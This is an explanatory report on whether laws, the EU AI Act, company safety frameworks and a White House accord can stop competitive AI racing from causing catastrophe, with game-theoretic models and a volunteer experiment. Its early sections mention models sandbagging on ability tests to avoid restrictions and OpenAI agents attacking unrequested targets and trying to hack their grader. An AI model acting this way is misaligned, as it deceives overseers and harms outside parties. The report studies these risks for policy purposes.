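# Are existing laws and industry commitments adequate to prevent an AI catastrophe driven by competition?

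## The danger, the protections in force and how to judge them

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI). They make models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data and can then write text and software, answer scientific questions and, when run as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day is called a frontier developer. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

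Some of the people who run these companies call the competition itself dangerous. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By September, executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, because they saw a race that they could not safely slow alone (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Karpf, an outside critic, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

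The concern is that AI developers will cut safety work to keep up with rivals, making a catastrophe more likely. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existing laws, government measures and company promises might prevent one, but whether they are adequate depends on how it would come about.

### From competition to catastrophe

A catastrophe driven by competition would start in the ordinary course of business, when one developer releases a better model, or is about to, and its rivals stand to lose customers and investors. Developers are then tempted to shorten testing, since it delays the product and brings in no revenue. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that holds a model back for further tests may lose market share to a less cautious one, while much of the harm from a bad model would fall on people who neither made it nor bought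 it.

Shortening tests is riskier in AI than in most industries because even full testing misses a lot. Developers cannot always predict what abilities a new model will have. Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model can therefore pass its tests despite having a dangerous ability or aims that differ from its developer's.

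Somebody then uses the model, with or without a public release, because the leading companies run more capable models internally than they sell. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that within six to 12 months one might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, though he adds that milder incidents happened at his own.

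Finally, some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall an engineered disease once it is released, or an open-weight model, whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are free for anyone to download. After most product failures, a manufacturer withdraws the product, a court awards damages and a legislature writes a better rule. Those remedies depend on enough of the world still working to apply them.

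Recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors that then help build their own successors, could speed all this up. Amodei says it began across the industry around the summer of 2026. If he is right, a developer that falls behind loses sales and also has to build its next model with a worse tool than its rival has. A month of extra testing would then set a developer back further than it used to, just as the models need more testing.

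None of these steps is inevitable. Competition can also reward caution, and Amodei has built Anthropic on that idea, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies became much more interested in the practice. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and his anecdote is not enough evidence to show which pressure is stronger.

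### Two kinds of harm and two kinds of race

The harm could come from misuse, such as a person using a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It could also come from loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that is able to undermine oversight, tends to do so, and runs in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked those abilities, but their evidence ended in December 2025, before the acceleration and the incidents that alarmed Amodei.

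Protections that work against misuse may not work against loss of control. A would-be attacker normally needs access to a model, so a developer can catch much misuse by vetting customers and filtering requests. But loss of control could begin on the developer's own computers during training or testing, before a rule that applies only at public release takes effect.

Companies and states are also in separate races. Companies compete for money and staff, and a government can in principle impose the same rules on all those within its borders, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying. States compete for economic and military advantage, and no higher authority governs them. The British policy institute Chatham House sees deadlock between the two most important states, the United States and China. In its view, the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty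 when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that open its companies' model weights and training to outsiders.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call for a slower pace in Amodei's September essay. But President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The race between companies and the race between countries also intensify each other. Amodei rejects a full pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

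### The protections of December 2026

The protections now in place differ greatly in legal force:

- US state laws. California's SB 53 is a transparency law: it obliges developers to publish safety policies and report incidents without setting a level of risk that they may not exceed.
- US federal executive measures. The White House issued an order on advanced AI in June 2026, which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, discusses, and met the companies about frontier rules in August, though Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the rulebook stayed out of public view.
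- The EU AI Act. In force since 2024, it places safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.
- Chinese rules. Binding regulations cover generative AI services, and a national AI Safety Governance Framework adds guidance without legal force.
- International declarations. These run from Bletchley in 2023, with its focus on safety, to New Delhi in 2026, where the text stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reported.
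- Company safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most contain if-then commitments, promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability.
- The White House accord. Six companies and President Trump signed this voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside audits but creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

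The list could get shorter or longer. Congress can override state laws with a federal one (pre-emption), and the effect would depend on whether the federal law required more than the state laws it displaced. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* also quotes a passage in which the accord's signatories accept that its measures may one day become law.

### Why adequacy needs a standard

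Nobody has agreed on what "adequate" means here. In banking, the Basel accords turn the goal of safety into capital requirements that an auditor can check. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical limits on risk. Bengio and colleagues found that AI safety frameworks typically contain no such limits, and no established mechanism exists for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The best-known AI policy indices mostly count laws and strategies, which is a poor measure of the harm those laws and strategies avert.

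Judging whether protections are adequate requires a standard. Without one, people who agree that every company obeys a transparency law can still disagree about whether the law is adequate, because a company that obeys it may still release a dangerous model. The standard cannot be zero risk, since no technology meets it. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but no authority has said how small they must be.

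One standard companies use is marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. In a race, this standard can let the total risk build up. Each developer compares its model with a rival's last one, finds only a slight increase in danger and goes ahead, and nobody has to justify the combined increase.

Without that number, a protection can be judged by five tests, which follow from the chain of events above. Each test covers a way the protection could fail to break that chain.

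1. Whom and what does it cover? Some rules apply only to models that took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, so a dangerous model might stay under the line.
2. Can it stop a model? Stopping power is the legal authority to block or halt the training, internal use or release of a model. A pure transparency law confers none. A developer could publish a weak policy, follow it to the letter and break no rule.
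3. Does it act in time? The first draft of the EU AI Act, in April 2021, had no provisions for general-purpose models; ChatGPT appeared while negotiators were still at work, and they had to write a new chapter. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.
4. Is it enforced? Somebody must be able to see a breach and punish it. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its Act, Chatham House reports, against an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest computing companies in 2026 alone. One proposed remedy for the lack of sight is the embedded evaluator, an independent outsider with access like an employee's who checks a developer's safety work.
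5. Does it hold when rivals do not comply? Some promises contain a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company relax a safeguard, or makes its restraint conditional, according to what its rivals do. Such a promise could give way at the height of a race, when it matters most.

Enforcement of voluntary commitments is hard to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued in 2024 that companies can break these commitments without serious repercussions. A reader replied in the comments that a company that breaks a promise can face claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading its shareholders, and can lose its employees' trust. Both can be right, because these consequences are real but may not deter a company that expects to lose the market.

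A protection that fails one test may still be useful if another protection covers the gap. Engineers call this defence in depth: several imperfect barriers with different weaknesses stop more than any one of them could. The benefit depends on the barriers failing independently. Competition puts pressure on all the voluntary ones at once, so the seven protections together may be weaker than seven independent ones would be. Even a protection that passes all five tests may not work, because the safeguard it requires might be technically weak.

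### What can count as evidence

The usual way to judge a safety rule is to count accidents before and after it. For a catastrophe that has not happened, both counts are zero. If the chance of catastrophe had been ten per cent in each of the four years since the release of ChatGPT, the probability of seeing none would still have been about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). Four years without a catastrophe therefore barely help distinguish a ten per cent yearly risk from no risk. Those years also include models unlike today's. Amodei points out that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents.

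The evidence that remains is indirect, and every kind has a characteristic weakness.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Under what conditions racing erodes safety | The results depend on the assumptions |
| Experiments and simulation games | How people or AI systems behave in a simplified race | The players risk little |
| Texts of laws and promises | What developers must do or say they will do | Words do not reveal conduct |
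| Compliance scores | Which promises companies visibly keep | Scorers see mainly what companies disclose |
| Conduct under competition | What companies did when restraint was costly | Cases are few and motives mixed |
| Incidents | Where safeguards failed in practice | Small failures may not resemble large ones, and some stay secret |
| Expert judgement | How informed people weigh the whole | Nobody has a track record on such events, and many have a stake |
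| Other dangerous industries | How self-regulation and law fared elsewhere | Most of those industries could learn from survivable disasters |

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in a useless or harmful rule, but waiting for proof leaves society exposed in the meantime. Chatham House expects that durable international rules may come only after a crisis has made the harm of inaction plain. Learning this way is slow and damaging even when people can repair the harm, and a catastrophe driven by competition might leave no chance to try again.

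## What formal models say about competition and safety

A formal model of a race specifies a few competitors, their possible choices, and what each stands to gain or lose. Researchers use it to work out which combinations of choices are stable, usually meaning that they form a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous the real competition is. They are more useful for identifying the conditions under which competition erodes safety, and therefore what a law or industry commitment would have to change.

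### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

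A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The ceiling μ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually too wide for a trailing team to close by cutting corners.

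If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the wins it would have had anyway become riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(ne).

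If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level s depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the value the runner-up loses when a rival wins. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so a wider margin lets the leader be more careful without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

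In the full results below, k is short for ne − e + 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(ne), at most 1 | 1 − μ/(ne), at least 0 |
| Only its own capability, x | x/k, at most 1 | 1 − nμ/((n+1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader, at most 1 | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) |

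Setting μ = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Nobody knows μ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts, and only the direction of the differences matters. Extra teams usually increase the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. Lower enmity never increases the danger, which is why Armstrong and colleagues favour joint projects, shared discoveries and mergers.

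Surprisingly, the risk in this model is lowest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they then can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. This result depends on two simplifications: the team with the highest score always wins, with no luck involved, and each team chooses only once, so none can watch a rival cut corners and respond.

### A worked example with two companies

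A smaller example shows how large a penalty would have to be to make companies careful, and when they would be careful without one. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

In a simple model, two companies compete for a prize worth 1, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. A hasty company beats a careful one 80% of the time, and two companies that make the same choice have equal chances. The risk of disaster is 2% if the winner is careful and 10% if it is hasty. The winner collects the prize only if no disaster follows. If one does, each company loses L, whoever caused it. When just one company is hasty, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%.

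| This company | Its rival | Chance of disaster | This company's payoff | Payoff if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 2% | 0.5 × 0.98 − 0.02L | 0.47 |
| Hasty | Careful | 8.4% | 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.084L | 0.636 |
| Careful | Hasty | 8.4% | 0.2 × 0.98 − 0.084L | 0.112 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 10% | 0.5 × 0.90 − 0.10L | 0.35 |

With L = 1, a company gets a higher payoff from being hasty whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore choose haste and get 0.35 each, although each would get 0.47 if both were careful, and the risk of disaster is five times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that switches to being careful on its own loses two thirds of its payoff and lowers the risk only from 10% to 8.4%.

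A penalty for haste can change this. Haste gains a company 0.166 of the prize against a careful rival (0.636 − 0.47) and 0.238 against a hasty one (0.35 − 0.112). Care is therefore the best choice, whatever the rival does, if the expected penalty (its size times the chance of having to pay it) exceeds about 0.24 of the prize. If market leadership were worth $100 billion and the regulator caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed about $95 billion. It would also have to apply whether or not the haste caused harm, because a company ruined by a disaster cannot pay.

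So far, a company's loss from a disaster, L, has been no larger than the value of the prize. Executives who expect to die in the disaster, or who care about the other people it would kill, might put L much higher. Against a careful rival, being careful is the better choice when 0.49 − 0.02L exceeds 0.72 − 0.084L, which requires L to be above about 3.6. Against a hasty rival, it is the better choice when 0.196 − 0.084L exceeds 0.45 − 0.10L, which requires L to be above about 15.9.

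Between those two values, each company prefers to be careful only if the other is. It is stable for both to be careful, but also for both to be hasty, and doubt about each other keeps the companies in the hasty outcome, which is worse. At L = 4, a company must be about 88% sure that its rival is careful before being careful is the better choice; at L = 8, it need be only 31% sure. Fines would still work in this range, but good evidence of each other's care matters more, because companies that have it do not need fines. At L = 1 such evidence is useless, because a company does better by being hasty even when it is certain that its rival is careful.

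These results depend on what the companies believe about the risk. A company that thinks haste brings a 3% risk of disaster instead of 10% would prefer care only if L were above about 36, even if its rival were careful. Two companies with the same values can therefore behave differently if one thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, is more hopeful about cooperation. In that model, shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, so under a well-designed scheme, joining can be a developer's best choice whatever the others do. This seems realistic for safety research that everyone can use. It is harder to see how it would apply to delay, since a company that waits loses customers to its rivals.

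### What rivals can see of each other

The finding that ignorance is safest would weaken the case for transparency laws, but later work qualifies it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the 2013 model but replaces the teams with two states and adds luck, so a lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The size of the increase depends on m, the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time.

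Openness about capabilities has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, unless m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6, in which case openness is more dangerous.

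Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme. Missile programmes were secret, and the US Air Force wrongly believed that it was far behind. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they do not test the model, because the researchers chose them to fit it.

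Another of their results is that danger rises when the eventual loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each competitor then bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This applies closely to frontier developers. All the leading companies run powerful models on their own computers, so the company that causes a disaster may not be the one that wins the market.

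*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that respond to each other over time. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a steady rate g, a fraction of top speed. Once the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

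The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it would be to race from the threshold:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, which means advancing together no faster than safety does.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, two level firms would each earn 0.4 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing. A leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340. That is about 1.5% less than it would earn by racing, which is enough to keep the race going.

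The middle range is the assurance problem from the worked example. Both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither gains by pacing if its rival always races. In the low range, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. But the firms consider only their own lost profits, so a hazard low enough for them to prefer racing could still be intolerable to everyone else.

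Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it. With g = ½, a firm that secretly breaks the pace gains a lasting lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if this lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as those from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag. But racing remains stable whatever the lag, so inspection makes mutual restraint possible but does not ensure it. When the hazard is low, even the shortest lag does not help.

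The conflict with the 2013 result is smaller than it looks because the models differ in what competitors can see and whether they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one choice, so teams that know the contest is close tend to rush. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see that a rival has sped up and respond. This difference favours disclosing companies' conduct, such as whether they ran the tests they promised, over ranking their capabilities. In practice, conduct and capability are hard to separate, since a report on an unreleased model reveals both.

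### How many companies, and why they hurry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that staying out of the race does not protect a firm from a disaster that others cause, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Similarly, in the worked example at L = 8, two hasty companies each expect to lose 0.35, and neither can do better by changing course alone.

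Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it increases the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources may allow more safety work, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer path, its rivals should slow down too.

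In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the size of these effects. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A "common rule" sets the same share for all three, at the level that maximizes their joint profits.

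| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

These results are outputs of a scenario. Gan took the 18-month and 75% inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

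The model is more useful for separating three reasons companies hurry. The first is impatience, since profits are worth more sooner. The second is that each of N companies counts only its own share of the risk that its speed adds, which is a third when there are three companies. The third is the contest for customers, because a head start wins them from rivals even though the industry as a whole gains nothing. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the accumulated hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this threshold is 8.3% a month: 0.25% for impatience, 0.5% for the uncounted risk and 7.5% for the contest. Under a common rule, the threshold is only r, or 0.25%.

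The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest depends on which factor is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the uncounted risk has been removed closes 39%, and the average across the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%. The contest's share is also large partly because Gan set the contest's strength so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. At assumed risks below about 12%, no contest strength makes them spend half.

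If one of the three companies adopts the common-rule level alone, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. In the worked example, which has a very different structure, one careful company achieves 20% of the possible reduction. Gan is also less confident than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow. When the prize is small compared with the rest of what the companies own, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up. A unilateral promise has some value in all these models, but none of them supports relying on it.

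Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing companies would respond by putting more into research as well, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety work and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Because the model leaves out how well the audits work, it cannot be used to show that the accord will fail, but it does explain why making the audits compulsory would leave companies with the incentive to hurry.

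Gan also finds that if each company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. The model counts only loss of control as a catastrophe, so it leaves out any harm a malicious reader could do with the findings.

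### Can competition reward safety?

All these models assume that haste helps a company win, but believers in a "race to the top" reject this assumption. Customers want reliable products, and a company with a reputation for care may attract better staff. In the worked example, a hasty company beats a careful one 80% of the time. If that figure were below about 57%, care would be the best choice at L = 1 without any penalty. Above about 60%, haste is best whatever the rival does. A fairly modest commercial reward for care could therefore change the outcome.

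Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets reward care about small risks and product accidents, because the customers who suffer can go elsewhere, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any damage beyond that costs it nothing. A disaster would also hurt the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt nuclear power's, but each company would bear only part of that loss. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for compulsory insurance, but this reasoning does not depend on insurance being the solution.

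Competition can therefore make chatbots more reliable while still giving too little protection against an engineered disease or a loss of control. The optimists have a good case for precautions that serve both purposes, such as stopping agents from ignoring instructions, but a much weaker one for a long delay to investigate a danger that no customer has noticed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses paired volunteers to test whether people in a race behave as the equations predict.

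### Is it a race at all?

Unlike a race, AI development may have no finish line or prize for coming first. Customers can switch to a later and better model, and several companies can prosper together. In Gan's model, when the contest is half as decisive, three racing companies take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms earn profits continuously with no finish line, and they still race when the hazard is low.

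A different objection concerns states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a "narrative" of a race has taken hold in the United States, while China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues fear that such a push could provoke the race it is meant to win. The United States might lose that race, and the race could lead to war or to a loss of human control over AI. They want the United States to improve safety at home and seek cooperation instead.

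A country that holds back because its rival seems relaxed could fall behind for good, since the rival may change its intentions or be hiding a programme. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is partly reassuring. In its model of two states, the one that is behind withholds a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or that the one behind is not very capable.

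In the assurance range of the worked example, officials can start a race by describing the situation as one. At L = 4, a government does best to be careful if it is 90% sure of its rival's restraint, but to hurry if it is only 80% sure. Talk of a race can push confidence below the threshold on both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall a case in which a mistaken belief had this effect. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

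Whatever China intends, the objection does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete for the same customers and would each gain from a head start over the others.

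## What experiments and simulation games show

Formal models assume that each competitor works out its best choice and makes it, but real people may be more or less careful than that. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this between June 2024 and July 2025 by paying volunteers to race each other. The volunteers took a lot of risks, but the evidence about why they did so is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

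### A race between paired volunteers

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The main analysis covers 338 of them; most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each person ran an imaginary company in one race against one anonymous opponent. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

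Each round paid both players 1 unit if they both played safe and 2 units if they both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At the 60% level, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

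Under these rules, players who never vary their choice can expect to earn the following amounts, in units:

| This player | Opponent | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At the 10% level, unsafe play earns more whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the opponent's choice, safe or unsafe, which is the assurance problem from the formal models.

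From the second round on, participants chose unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% level and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting data. People did not play significantly more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured with a choice between six gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

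The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had surprised them. People in it played unsafe about eight percentage points more often than the others, a difference that was just statistically significant. But the researchers recruited this group later than the others, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

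Raising the maximum chance of a setback, in which a player lost everything, from 60% to 90% had no measurable effect. This is indirect evidence about penalties, because a setback works much like a fine that grows with unsafe conduct. But each person played only one race and learned about any setback at the end, so nobody could learn from being punished. A company that has already paid a fine might respond differently.

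A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

### Copying an unsafe rival and falling behind

The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Such analyses help generate ideas, but a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

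The main analysis is a logistic regression, which estimates how various circumstances change the odds of an unsafe choice (the probability of choosing unsafe divided by the probability of choosing safe). A positive coefficient means higher odds. The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if no real effect existed, and by convention researchers look for a value below 0.05. The fullest version gives these results:

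| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent has just played unsafe | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 1.8 times as high |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 26% lower |
| Extra effect of that step if the player has just played unsafe | 0.466 (p = 0.011) | More than cancels the 26% fall |
| The player chose unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p between 0.05 and 0.1) | 24% higher |

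The stronger finding is that players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice. If a player who had just played safe would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing unsafe next, seeing the opponent play unsafe would raise that chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. The 26% figure applies only when both players have just played safe. For a player who has just played unsafe, being further ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe play. In a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position for all players, the coefficient is 0.065, which is close to zero and has the opposite sign. The title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, therefore overstates the findings.

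Both effects are also weaker in the type of regression the researchers registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. The coefficient for copying falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the one for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064), so both narrowly miss the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that settled into unsafe play early and stayed there. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the coefficients as causal effects, since each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

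### The evolutionary model

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who tend to imitate whoever earns more. Each player follows one of four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, start safe and then copy the opponent's last move, or start unsafe and then copy. A player using strategy B who meets a user of strategy A switches to A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))), where f is a strategy's expected earnings and β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random.

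When earnings matter a lot (β = 2), the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is to always play unsafe. At 60%, the most common strategy is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start safe and then copy. Always playing safe never lasts as a strategy, because a rival can play unsafe once, then play safe and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that rival has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 units, against 59 for a player in a pair that stays safe throughout. One small breach can therefore win the whole prize, and even a severe penalty does little to deter it if the penalty is proportional to how often the player breaks the rule.

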